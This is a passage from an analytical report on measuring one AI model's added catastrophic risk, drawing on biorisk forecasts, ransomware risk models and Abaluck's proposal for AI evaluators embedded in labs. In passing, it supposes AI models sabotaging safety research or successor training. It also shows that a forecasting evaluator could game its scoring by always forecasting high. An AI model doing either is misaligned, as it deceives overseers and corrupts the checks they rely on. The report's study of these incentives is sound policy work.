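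Strictly, the 5% should exclude the risk from sabotage, but a panel's total already includes whatever sabotage the panel expects. The difference is negligible when the chance of sabotage is 0.1%. If the chance were 50%, a panel's total of 5% would consist of 4 points without sabotage and 1 point added by it, whereas the simple multiplication would attribute 1.25 points to sabotage.

The calculation can show when a rating doesn't follow from a developer's own assumptions. A developer who put the chance of sabotage at 10% and called the added risk "very low" would be describing an added risk of 0.25 percentage points, or one in 400. Neither the calculation nor a forecast of the total can reveal a mistake in the chance of sabotage, which is the hardest part to estimate.

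### Harm after the horizon

A model can do its worst damage after the forecast period ends. Thieves might copy a model this year and use it for an attack in 2031, or the model might corrupt the training of its successors. A release that added 0.005 percentage points of risk within 12 months and 0.5 points by 2050 would still pass under the 12-month ceiling of 0.01%. Adding up the 12-month shares would also miss the later harm. Aviation regulators avoid this problem by averaging the risk of a failure condition over the whole operating life of every aircraft of a type.

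Lengthening the horizon, the obvious remedy for AI, makes both checks much weaker. Moving from 12 months to 2050 raises the ceiling 600-fold, from 0.01% to 6%. The sum would need shares for models that nobody has built yet, which no developer can report. The sabotage calculation works better for delayed harm, because a model that corrupts safety research this year could raise the chance of a catastrophe at any time until 2100, and a total for 2100 covers all of those years.

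## Forecasting risk given a capability: the 2025 biorisk study

A developer can't feed a test result for its own model into a field-wide total, but it can use the result with a conditional forecast if the condition is a test that a model either passes or fails. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, collected such forecasts about epidemics. The median expert put the risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3% a year, and at 1.5% a year if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The difference of 1.2 percentage points a year is not the amount of risk that each model that passes the test adds.

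### What the experts forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* draws on a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records in geopolitical tournaments. Of the experts, 27 had worked in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. The institute approached roughly 1,500 experts and warned them to expect five to 15 hours of work, and only about 3% finished the survey. People who already worried about AI and bioweapons may have been more willing to put in that time.

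The main question was how likely a human-caused epidemic was to kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. Participants answered it again under 13 scenarios in which large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, had reached some level of performance by the first quarter of 2026. Several of the scenarios raised the median expert's forecast about as much as the virology scenario did, and the generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

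The virology scenario uses the Virology Capabilities Test. A typical question describes a laboratory experiment and asks which factors to change to fix a problem. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work, and 322 remained after review. To get a human score for comparison, SecureBio gave virologists questions in the areas they considered their strongest, so an AI model that scores higher has outperformed specialists in their own areas.

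Other scenarios were about what people could do with AI's help. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus. The experts then assumed that companies kept the weights of their most capable models private and guarded against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). They also assumed that major economies required companies selling synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. With all these measures, the median fell to 0.4%, which removes 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that the capability had added.

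### From a test result to 1.2 points a year

This is much closer to a per-model figure than LEAP's totals are. It covers one year and one kind of harm, and a developer can test whether a model meets the condition, which isn't possible with LEAP's rapid scenario.

Suppose a developer gives its new model the virology test and the model matches the top team. The developer subtracts the 0.3% baseline from the experts' 1.5% and reports an added risk of 1.2 points a year, or one extra epidemic every 83 years on average. Each epidemic kills at least 100,000 people, so the model adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. An assessor who applies the FRONTIER Act's benefit test and values a life at $10 million would then look for benefits of more than $12 billion a year.

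The subtraction needs a small correction. The 0.3% is an unconditional forecast, so it already includes some chance that AI would pass the test by early 2026. Call that chance q, and write B for the risk if no AI passes. Treating the medians as one person's opinions,

0.3% = q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × B

If q is 10%, B is about 0.17% and the capability adds 1.33 points instead of 1.2. q can't be above 20%, because B would then be negative. Most experts expected AI to take years longer to pass, so q was presumably small and the correction makes little difference.

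### Which model the increase belongs to

A far bigger problem is that the condition didn't name a model. The experts assumed that AI could match the virologists, and their 1.5% is the total risk if so, however many models have the capability. If six developers each reported 1.2 points because their models had passed, the sum would be 7.2 points, and adding the baseline would give 7.5% a year, five times the experts' forecast. AIRO's condition about the top score on an index has the same problem.

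A regulator could assign the whole increase to the first model that passes, since blocking its release would have kept the capability out of the world, at least for a while. A second model that was as capable and as easy to misuse would then add almost nothing, because an attacker could already use the first. Two identical models released a month apart would have figures of 1.2 points and almost zero.

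The regulator could instead treat the 1.2 points as the joint effect of all the models that pass and divide them using a rule such as the Shapley value. Six interchangeable models would then get 0.2 points each.

The safeguard forecasts suggest instead that the added risk comes mainly from the capable model that is easiest to misuse. For example, one company's model might have good filters and add only 0.1 points of risk on its own, while another company publishes the weights of an equally capable model that would add 1.2 points on its own. If the filtered model comes out first, it adds 0.1 points and the open one adds the other 1.1. If the open model comes out first, it adds all 1.2 and the filtered one adds nothing. The open model accounts for nearly all of the added risk in either order, even though both models would get the same score on the virology test.

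A developer can't claim the 0.4% forecast for itself just because it has good filters, either. The forecast assumes safeguards across the industry and a legal screening requirement for companies that don't make AI. One careless rival, or one large economy without screening, would be enough to make that assumption false.

A later model may also be more dangerous than the first one to pass, but a pass mark can't show this, because a model that barely matched the top team and one that doubled the team's score would both meet the condition. The choice of pass mark also affects which model counts as first. According to *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, OpenAI's GPT-4o had matched the median virologist within their own narrow area of expertise. If the condition had been matching the median virologist instead of the top team, the increase in risk would have been attributed to GPT-4o or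 an older model.

### A test score as a sign of other things

Even the combined effect of the models that pass may be less than 1.2 points. An expert who imagines AI matching top virologists by early 2026 is also imagining fast progress, and will expect better models by 2028, the year of the forecast. If, for example, those later models accounted for 0.7 of the 1.2 points, withdrawing every model that passed would remove only 0.5 points, provided the later models arrived anyway.

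The median expert forecast a lower risk given that half of all non-experts could make live influenza virus (1.25%) than given a high score on a test (1.5%), although the first sounds much more alarming. Experts may have taken the test score as a sign of broad ability that would help with many viruses. With only 46 experts, the difference could also be noise.

*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews how far such tests are from an estimate of real-world risk. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) tries to get explicitly from test results to a risk estimate for one threat, an epidemic started by an individual or a very small group. Righetti estimates that the yearly risk would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% without further mitigations if a trial showed that AI enables an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering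 to synthesise influenza virus, and if AI also helped produce attack plans that an expert panel judged satisfactory.

He estimates that the number of people able to engineer a virus rises 11-fold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but that the risk rises only about sevenfold. Most of the newly able people have less training, and he assumes that people with less training are less likely to try. A developer that looked only at the increase in capable people would overstate the danger.

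Righetti's increase of 0.85 points isn't far from the institute's 1.2, and six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed his work gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. This agreement is only modest support, since Righetti also co-wrote the institute's study. His 90% ranges are also very wide, from 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI capabilities and from 0.15% to 13% with them, and the top of the first range is higher than the middle of the second.

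### The condition came true early

Most of the institute's experts expected the capabilities in the study to arrive between 2030 and 2040, and the median respondent thought AI would not match the top virology team until after 2030. After seeing how much the forecasts depended on this condition, the researchers worked with SecureBio to compare AI with the best of five teams of virologists. They found that OpenAI's o3 had matched that team by April 2025. AI had probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long-form questions about creating biological threats.

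TIME's *In the Loop* (2025) concluded that human-caused pandemics could now be five times as likely as a year earlier. Taken at face value, the forecasts support this, since the experts put the risk at 1.5% if AI passed the test, which it did.

An expert who expected AI to pass the test only after 2030 was wrong, perhaps because AI as a whole was further ahead than the expert thought. In that case, the 1.5% forecast might stand. But the test may instead have been easier for AI than it looked, which would make passing it a weaker sign of danger. An expert who concluded this would sensibly abandon the 1.5%, even though its condition had been met.

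### The later survey

The institute was soon able to ask forecasters about a real test instead of a hypothetical one. In August 2025 the nonprofit Active Site told it about a randomised trial of whether LLMs help novices do laboratory work. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results came out, and most of them again afterwards.

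The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, while the others could also use several LLMs from the summer of 2025, including some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. In the internet group, 6.6% completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% in the LLM group, which would be five people and four if the groups were about the same size. The difference was not statistically significant, but a trial with so few successes could easily fail to detect a doubling of the completion rate.

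Forecasters had expected much more, with median predictions of 12% for the internet group and 27% for the LLM group. Superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. Parry and colleagues warn that these differences between types of forecaster are noisy.

The survey's outcome was slightly broader than the original study's, because an epidemic that caused $1 trillion in damage also counted. The median forecast for 2028 was nevertheless 0.3% before the trial results and 0.2% after them. The table compares these with the earlier forecasts.

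| Assumption | Who answered | Median risk in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Experts, original study | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top virology team | Experts, original study | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | Experts, original study | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards and screening | Experts, original study | 0.4% |
| None, before the trial results | All groups, later survey | 0.3% |
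| None, after the trial results | All groups, later survey | 0.2% |
| A new trial finds 25% success with LLMs and 5% without | All groups, later survey | 0.7% |
| A new trial finds 50% success | All groups, later survey | 1.3% |

The fifth row gives the strongest reason to doubt that the 1.5% forecast applies today. By the time of the later survey, o3 had already matched the virologists. If the new respondents had accepted the earlier conditional forecast, their median should have been near 1.5%, but it was a fifth of that. They were different people, with a larger proportion of superforecasters, and some may not have known about o3's result. But the generalist forecasters in the original study had broadly agreed with the experts, so the change of panel probably doesn't explain a gap this large.

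Respondents also disagreed widely. Before the trial results, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. If two respondents, one at 0.005% and one at 1%, agreed that a capability multiplies the risk by five, the first would say it adds 0.02 percentage points and the second would say it adds four. The range was much narrower in the second survey, but respondents had by then seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial results, so some may have moved towards the group without being persuaded by the evidence.

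A trial is a better condition than a written test because it measures whether people can do the work. But Active Site's trial didn't isolate the effect of one model, because participants had several LLMs and the comparison group had none. To measure what a new model adds to those already available, a developer would have to give the comparison group its competitors' best models. That trial would probably need far more than 153 people, because the difference between two good models is likely to be smaller than between a good model and a search engine.

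### Whether 1.5% is now the baseline

The later survey is a good reason not to use 1.5% as today's baseline, but 0.2% is also out of date because it reflects a trial of models from mid-2025. Respondents expected that only 7% of the LLM group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Forecasters overestimated AI in this trial, but they have more often underestimated its progress. By August 2026, Anthropic thought its models might already significantly increase some attackers' chance of success. For a current baseline, a panel would have to answer the question again with current models in mind.

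The choice between 0.2% and 1.5% matters less than it seems for a developer about to release a model, because AI can already match top virologists whether or not the new model is released. That capability is present in both of the worlds that MR(m) compares, so its effect cancels out. The new model may still add risk by being cheaper, easier to misuse or better at something the test doesn't cover, but the study has no estimate of how much. To get one from forecasts like these, a panel would have to forecast risk under a condition that no existing model meets, and use a new condition each time a model met the old one.

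The size of the increase matters a great deal if the baseline excludes other AI models, as the FRONTIER Act's does for information, because an assessor would then attribute the full increase to every model that passes the test. That would be roughly 1.2 points a year for an assessor who trusted the original study, but might be almost nothing for one who trusted the later survey.

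## Building one model's risk from its parts: nine cyberattack risk models

The experts in the biorisk study had to estimate a yearly risk from a test result in a single judgment. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) divides that judgment into smaller ones. An analyst using the method chooses attack scenarios, splits each into measurable parameters and estimates the risk without AI. The analyst then picks tests of what an AI model can do, asks experts how each parameter would change if a model did well on those tests, and combines the answers into one figure.

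Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Their risk models (calculations, not AI systems) cover attacks ranging from an amateur redirecting a company's invoices to a state stealing missile designs. Combining the types of attacker, target and method in existing lists gives 560 possible scenarios. The team dropped unrealistic ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence firms, and favoured attacks that have been common.

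The most detailed scenario is a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. A gang of about ten people breaks in through a flaw in the company's internet-facing software. The gang copies the company's data, encrypts the originals and demands money to restore them and keep the copies private.

### The risk without AI

Each risk model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. For the baseline, the team estimated all four assuming that attackers get no significant help from AI.

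To count the gangs, they started with about 700 groups and individuals who carry out attacks with ransomware from larger criminal organisations. They assumed that 200 of these were ten-person gangs, that 40% of those gangs targeted companies of the right size, and that 40% of the remaining gangs both encrypted data and threatened to publish it. They then multiplied by 29%, the approximate share of ransomware attacks that start with a software flaw, which left roughly 10 gangs, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

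Data on attempts are scarce because criminals don't report their failed attacks. The team calculated that a gang has enough staff for about 150 attempts a year. They got 350 by working backwards from known successes, and 400 by assuming that a gang needs one ransom a month to stay motivated. They settled on 200. Both of the higher figures assume that about 10% of attempts succeed, so a mistake about the success rate could also affect the estimated number of attempts.

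They estimated the chance of success using nine steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. The most likely values were 60% for getting in, 50% for running malicious code, 70% for gaining administrator rights, 85% for finding the important systems and 65% for spreading to them. For the remaining steps, they were 90% for collecting the data, 90% for keeping remote control of the infected machines, 85% for sending the data out and 80% for encrypting the victim's files. Each value is the probability that a step succeeds if the previous one did. The attack needs all nine steps, so its chance of success is the product of the nine probabilities, 6.4%.

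A successful attack costs about $815,000. Recovery accounts for $650,000 of this, and the other $165,000 is the average ransom, since about 30% of victims pay and the mean payment is $550,000. Rounding the damage to $0.8 million gives

10 × 200 × 6.4% × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

A cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline. To test whether such a review would catch mistakes, Murray and colleagues sent one reviewer 12 probabilities after falsifying three of them, along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three.

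### From test scores to parameters

The team used two benchmarks to gauge what an AI model can do. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench of real software flaws from programs that pay people to report them. The team ranked the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty and matched every parameter to one of the two benchmarks. For example, it used BountyBench to help estimate the number of gangs and the chance of getting in, and Cybench to help estimate the chance of encrypting the victim's files.

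The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each question, the experts estimated one parameter, assuming that a given task was the hardest an AI model could reliably solve and that the gang had full access to the model. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They discussed their answers in a workshop run by superforecasters, then answered again. With ten parameters and five tasks for each, every expert made 50 sets of estimates per round. The team skipped the four steps that already had a baseline of 85% or more.

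A developer can then look up a model's risk from its benchmark results, but the conversion is rough. OpenAI's Codex, running o3, had solved five BountyBench tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty, counting from the easiest. The team added these ranks to get 113. The ranks of the 14 easiest tasks add up to 105, so they treated Codex as able to solve those 14. It had solved only two of those 14 and three much harder tasks.

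### The estimated effect of AI

To combine the answers, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value from that expert's range for each parameter, and multiplies the values to get a yearly loss. Repeating this many times produces a range of losses. The most detailed results come from simulated experts, which were copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the team instructed to answer as, say, a malware analyst or a network defender.

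The simulated experts' 90% range for yearly losses was $8.8 million to $1.7 billion with the best AI of October 2025, and $30 million to $2.9 billion with AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

The most likely total with the AI of 2025 was $103 million, almost the same as the baseline, but the two aren't comparable because the baseline is a simple multiplication and the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution. Multiplying the simulated experts' most likely values the same way gives a fairer, though still rough, comparison.

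| | Without AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11.0% | 14.1% |
| Damage per success | $0.82m | $0.91m | $0.95m |
| Losses per year | $104m | $258m | $590m |

The first total is $104 million instead of $102 million because it uses the unrounded damage figure. On these figures, the AI of 2025 multiplies losses by about 2.5. Taken separately, the higher chance of success would multiply losses by 1.7, the extra gangs by 1.2, and more attempts and greater damage by 1.1 each.

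AI raised the estimated losses in seven of the nine scenarios, and amateur phishing had the largest increase. Losses appeared to fall in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but Murray and colleagues think part of the fall came from how the simulated experts gave their ranges. The team calculated the average of an unbounded quantity as

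(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the baseline damage is most likely $1 million, with a range of $0.1 million to $10 million. The average is then $2.35 million. If a simulated expert thought AI made no difference but gave a narrower range of $0.5 million to $1.5 million, the average would fall to $1 million.

### People and simulated experts compared

The human experts estimated AI's effect only for the scenario of ransomware attacks on smaller companies. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the parameters are multiplied, and the humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger, sometimes more than ten times as large. If the humans are right, the table greatly understates AI's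 effect.

Both groups gave some odd answers. One human expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline without AI, and another gave identical answers for every task on one parameter. The simulated experts sometimes estimated less danger from AI that could solve a harder task, even though they were told it could also solve all the easier ones. The humans became less certain as the tasks got harder, which is sensible for abilities that nobody has seen yet, but the simulated experts' uncertainty followed no clear pattern.

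Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), including Murray, drew on a workshop with 22 experts for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. They warn that simulating experts with AI makes the process circular, because the AI systems that supply the estimates have the same design as the ones being assessed. The ransomware figures are an extreme case, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated the experts and its own Cybench score helped define the best AI of 2025.

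Murray and colleagues reply that simulated experts only have to match human forecasters to be useful, since they can make thousands of estimates quickly and cheaply. But they call the approach experimental and recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions.

### What a panel's total doesn't provide

If a developer's tests show that a new model can solve harder tasks than the old one, the result of the ransomware calculation changes, while LEAP's forecast of 5% by 2100 stays the same.

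Building the estimate from parts also makes disagreements easier to trace. At the human experts' workshop, some thought AI would bring new gangs into the business. Others said the main barrier to entry isn't technical, and pointed out that the ransomware group LockBit had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. If one expert expects 20 gangs, another expects 10, and they agree on everything else, the first will forecast exactly twice the losses. Security firms could try to count the gangs to see who is closer. If two LEAP panelists forecast 2% and 4%, readers can't tell from those figures what the panelists disagree about.

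Some of the results can also be checked against real losses. Murray and colleagues note that if a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and real losses don't change, its estimates need a review. This check is difficult because reported losses differ widely between sources and, according to Jackson and colleagues, incident records often don't show whether AI was involved. Still, ransomware attacks happen every day, so evidence accumulates far faster than for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

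### Missing attacks and linked parameters

The nine scenarios cover only part of cybercrime, and the team often had to narrow them further to get usable estimates. Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current methods may therefore produce lower bounds on risk. A company can use a lower bound to help choose between two safeguards, but not to show that a model is safe.

New kinds of attack are especially hard to include because their baseline has zero attackers, and multiplying zero by any effect of AI still gives zero. Murray and colleagues defend their focus on familiar attacks by saying that new ones are probably a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months. This argument is weaker for a model that thieves could copy and use for years.

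The ransomware scenario can't produce a catastrophe as the FRONTIER Act defines it. The Act requires a single incident with more than $1 billion in damage, and even losses of $1.7 billion a year would come from many separate attacks costing around $1 million each. The published range reflects uncertainty about average losses, not the losses possible in an especially bad year. Murray and colleagues accept that they probably underestimate risks in which rare, extreme events cause much of the damage, and they advise modelling those separately.

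Another difficulty is that parameters can rise together. An AI model that is good at writing malware is probably good at hiding it, and a higher success rate might attract more gangs. Suppose the number of gangs is equally likely to be 10 or 30, each gang makes one attempt, and the chance of success is equally likely to be 5% or 15%. If the two are unrelated, the expected number of successes is 20 × 10%, or 2. If they are always both high or both low, it is the average of 0.5 and 4.5, or 2.5.

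The method captures some of these links, but not the one between the success rate and the number of gangs. Each step's probability is conditional on success at the previous step, and each run of the simulation uses one expert's answers throughout. Adding every link would take a lot of work, since ten parameters form 45 pairs. Jackson and colleagues also note that the extra estimates could introduce more uncertainty than they remove.

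The benchmarks are also imperfect stand-ins for real attacks. Neither tests whether an AI model can negotiate a ransom or trick an employee, and the human experts disagreed strongly about whether an AI that is good at hacking would get more victims to pay. Murray and colleagues agree that measuring attackers' success with and without AI would be better. But such trials are expensive, can't realistically include elite state hackers, and cover only existing AI, whereas experts can estimate the effect of a score that no model has reached. A benchmark stops being useful once models solve all of it, because the method then gives them all the same risk figure, however much their abilities differ.

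### With and without one particular model

The $258 million in the table comes from comparing a world without useful AI with one in which every gang has unrestricted access to AI of a given ability, whoever developed it. It therefore isn't the marginal risk of any one AI model.

An analyst could get a marginal risk in dollars by running the calculation twice. Suppose the best model on the market has the abilities in the table's middle column and a new model has those in the last column. The new model would add $486 million a year in risk compared with no AI, but $332 million compared with the existing model.

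These figures assume that safeguards don't work. Murray and colleagues left safeguards out because people still find ways around them, but suggest that analysts could multiply the figures by the chance that an attacker gets full access. If that chance were 25% and gangs used the rival's model whenever they failed to get full access, the $332 million would fall to $83 million. The team also left out new defences because they think attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders.

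Using existing AI as the baseline would also reduce the need for data on attacks without AI. Jackson and colleagues expect such data to become increasingly hard to find, as attackers use AI in ways that outsiders can't see.

### Comparing the sum with a panel's total

Adding up the risk from each scenario gives a total that can be compared with a panel's forecast. This resembles the earlier check on developers' figures, except that the parts are kinds of attack instead of AI models. To match a panel's question, the risk models would need to give the probability of a catastrophe instead of average losses.

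Suppose the event is an AI-assisted cyberattack that causes more than $1 billion in damage within a year. Analysts model attacks on power grids, banks and hospitals, and estimate probabilities of 2%, 2% and 1%. These add up to 5%, but a panel forecasts 12%.

The analysts may have left out important attacks or set some parameters too low, or the panel may be too worried. To narrow this down, someone could ask the panelists to divide their 12% among the same scenarios. If they assigned 5% to grids, banks and hospitals and 7% to everything else, the analysts would need to consider more scenarios. If they assigned 11% to those three targets, the disagreement would mostly be about parameters, and the panelists could forecast those next.

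The sum could also be higher than the panel's total, perhaps because some losses are counted twice. The team's risk model for criminals who sell stolen passwords already includes the ransomware losses that follow, so a separate model of gangs that buy passwords would count those losses again. Or the panelists might expect safeguards and better defences, which the nine risk models don't allow for, to prevent some attacks.

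Jackson and colleagues recommend building several risk models of the same danger because differences between their results can show which assumptions matter most. Two risk models with very different totals may still point to the same safeguard as the most helpful, which may be all a decision-maker needs to know.

The analysts could be wrong even if the sum matched the panel's total. They might have left out some scenarios, which would make the sum too low, and some safeguards, which would make it too high, and these errors could cancel out. Even a correct total wouldn't confirm the figure for one AI model.

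## Forecasting disaster given one model's release: the Abaluck proposal

The ransomware calculation needed dozens of separate estimates from every expert. A regulator could ask more directly how likely a disaster is if a developer releases a particular model. The economist Jason Abaluck proposes a system built on such questions in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026). The answers would be closer to a per-model figure than any panel forecast described so far, but they would not be the model's marginal risk.

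### Forecasters inside every lab

Under the June 2026 proposal, a government or outside agency would build several forecasting systems on top of leading AI models. These "evaluators" would have read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every frontier lab. Each would independently forecast events such as a biological disaster 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead, assuming the lab continues its current work or proceeds with its planned work. A high enough probability would trigger regulation, most naturally a pause in frontier development. Work could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen for a fixed period.

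Abaluck wants regulators to act before a model demonstrates a dangerous capability. Under many existing proposals, regulators would act only after a test result, but the test may be a poor proxy for danger, or the dangerous change may first appear in an ability that nobody measures.

The evaluators would run in sealed environments and output only probabilities and, for the regulator, explanatory records, so that a system built on one company's model couldn't leak another company's code. Labs wouldn't know which models were used to evaluate them, which should make collusion harder. Before relying on the evaluators, the agency would compare them with human forecasters on questions that resolve often, such as release dates and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. In June, Abaluck rated AI forecasters below proven superforecasters, but that gap has since largely closed.

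The proposal does not specify how high the probability must be to justify action. Abaluck considers a 10% risk of extinction within a year a clear case for immediate action, but that is a thousand times AIRO's 12-month forecast for a smaller catastrophe. He also suggests that the headline number might be the largest of the separate risks. With four risks of 3% each, the headline number would be 3%, although the chance of at least one disaster could be as high as 12%.

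### The five parts of the sample question

Abaluck wants every question to be as precise as a prediction market contract. His five-part example is about GPT-7, a future OpenAI model. The table matches the five parts with the six differences between field-wide totals and per-model figures.

| Part | What the example specifies | Difference it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI offers general access to GPT-7 through its programming interface before June 1, 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards | Scope, and some of the assumptions about safeguards |
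| Outcome | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least 1 million people | Severity threshold |
| Horizon | By June 1, 2029 | Time horizon |
| Place | Anywhere in the world | None of the six |
| Causal role | Access to GPT-7 is a "but-for or substantial contributing factor" | Causal role |

The condition specifies which safeguards GPT-7 lacks, such as identity checks on customers with high-risk biology queries. Forecasters still have to guess what rivals do and whether the law requires companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. The experts in the 2025 biorisk study expected such measures to make a large difference.

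The horizon also varies with the release date. A model released on the last permitted day would have a year to contribute to a disaster, but one released on January 1, 2028, would have 17 months. A deadline of 12 months after release would give both the same amount of time. Specifying where the deaths must occur matters mainly if a national regulator wants to count only those in its own country, since the panels' catastrophe questions already count deaths worldwide.

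None of the five parts supplies a baseline, though the causal role comes close. Suppose there is a 1% chance that attackers use GPT-7 to cause such a disaster and a 0.4% chance that one happens with only other AI involved, for a total of 1.4%. Without GPT-7, some attackers would turn to a rival's model and the total would be 1.1%, so GPT-7's marginal risk is 0.3 percentage points. But the answer to the sample question is 1%, because GPT-7 would be a substantial factor in every attack that used it.

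If the question counted only disasters that would not have happened without GPT-7, the answer would be 0.3%, assuming GPT-7 didn't also prevent any disasters. That version would be hard to resolve, because someone would have to decide what the attackers would have achieved with a rival's model.

To get the marginal risk, a regulator would have to drop the fifth part of the question and ask about all AI-assisted disasters, once with the release of GPT-7 and once without it. If the fifth part stayed, the answer without the release would be zero by definition, because nobody would have access to GPT-7, and subtracting it would leave the original 1%.

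### Why subtracting two forecasts can mislead

Abaluck concedes that forecasts of how a decision would change the risk are, in principle, more relevant to that decision. He still asks for forecasts of the risk if the model is released, because the effect of regulation depends heavily on its details, while a high forecast is enough to show that some action is needed.

That is a fair reason to raise an alarm, but a weaker reason to pause a particular developer. If the risk from all AI-assisted disasters is 3% with a release and 2.9% without it, stopping the release achieves very little. The 3% forecast would raise the same alarm if the risk without the release were 0.5%. The rule for ending a pause could also go wrong, because if 2.9 of the 3 percentage points come from elsewhere, nothing this developer does will lower the forecast much.

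Subtracting the forecast of disaster without the release from the forecast with it does not isolate the release's effect, because whether a model is released is also evidence about other risks. Suppose a developer will release its model only if safety tests look good, and there is a 50% chance that they will. Rivals build their models in similar ways, so bad results would also suggest that the rivals' models are less safe.

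| | Tests look good | Tests look bad |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of disaster if the developer releases | 1.5% | 6% |
| Risk of disaster if it doesn't | 1% | 4% |
| Effect of releasing | +0.5 points | +2 points |
| What the developer does | Releases | Holds back |

Releasing the model adds risk in both columns. But the developer releases only when the tests look good, so a forecaster asked before the tests should put the risk at 1.5% given release and 4% given no release. The difference makes release appear to lower the risk by 2.5 points, whereas releasing regardless of the tests would raise it by 1.25 points on average.

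The earlier formula for marginal risk, (T − B)/q, fails in the same way if B is a forecast conditional on no release. Here T is 2.75%, the average of 1.5% and 4%, so the formula again gives (2.75 − 4)/0.5 = −2.5 percentage points. Both forecasts are accurate and the arithmetic is right, so a better forecaster or scoring system would not fix the error.

The difference between the two forecasts can also overstate the release's effect. Suppose a developer releases early only when competition is fierce, the background risk is 4% in a fierce year and 1% in a calm one, and early release adds 0.5 percentage points in either. The forecast is then 4.5% given early release and 1% without it, and the difference of 3.5 points is seven times the true effect.

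Abaluck's sample condition is open to both errors, since OpenAI might skip the enhanced safeguards because tests found GPT-7 poor at biology or because the company was racing a rival. A forecaster who imagined the first reason would give a low probability of disaster, and one who imagined the second would give a high one, even if they agreed on how much the safeguards help.

### What decision markets add

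People who study decision markets have worked on closely related problems. The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that governments and companies should use these markets to choose policies. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) defines a decision market as a set of prediction markets, one for each option, and a rule for choosing among the options based on the forecasts. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) describes how, after the choice, the organiser cancels all trades on the rejected options because nobody will find out how those options would have turned out.

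Cancelling trades on the option not chosen gives traders a reason to lie. Suppose a regulator will choose whichever of two options has the lower forecast risk, and the market forecasts a 5% risk if a model is released and a 1% risk if it is delayed. One trader knows the true figures are 2% and 1%. If she only corrects the release forecast to 2%, the regulator still chooses delay, her trades on release are cancelled, and she earns nothing. If she also pushes the delay forecast up to 3%, the regulator releases the model, which doubles the true risk from 1% to 2%. She profits from her correct trades on release and loses nothing on her false trades on delay, because those are cancelled.

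Othman and Sandholm (2010) proved that when the decision-maker always takes the option with the highest forecast chance of success, a trader in their setting can always gain by exaggerating.

Abaluck's tripwire has a similar weakness, even though his evaluators don't have to trade. If a high forecast leads to a pause, the release doesn't happen and nobody can score the forecast. An evaluator that lost points for every error on resolved questions but none on void ones would do best by always forecasting a risk high enough to cause a pause.

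The standard remedy is to leave part of the decision to chance. According to *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), Chen, Kash and colleagues showed in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (2011) that honesty is strictly the best policy in these markets only if the decision is random and every option has some chance of being chosen. The organiser can then multiply the gains and losses on forecasts about unlikely options to make up for their rarity. If the regulator follows the market 99% of the time and does the opposite 1% of the time, the multiplier for the unlikely option is about 100. The trader's lie about delay would then cost her as much, on average, as if delay were certain.

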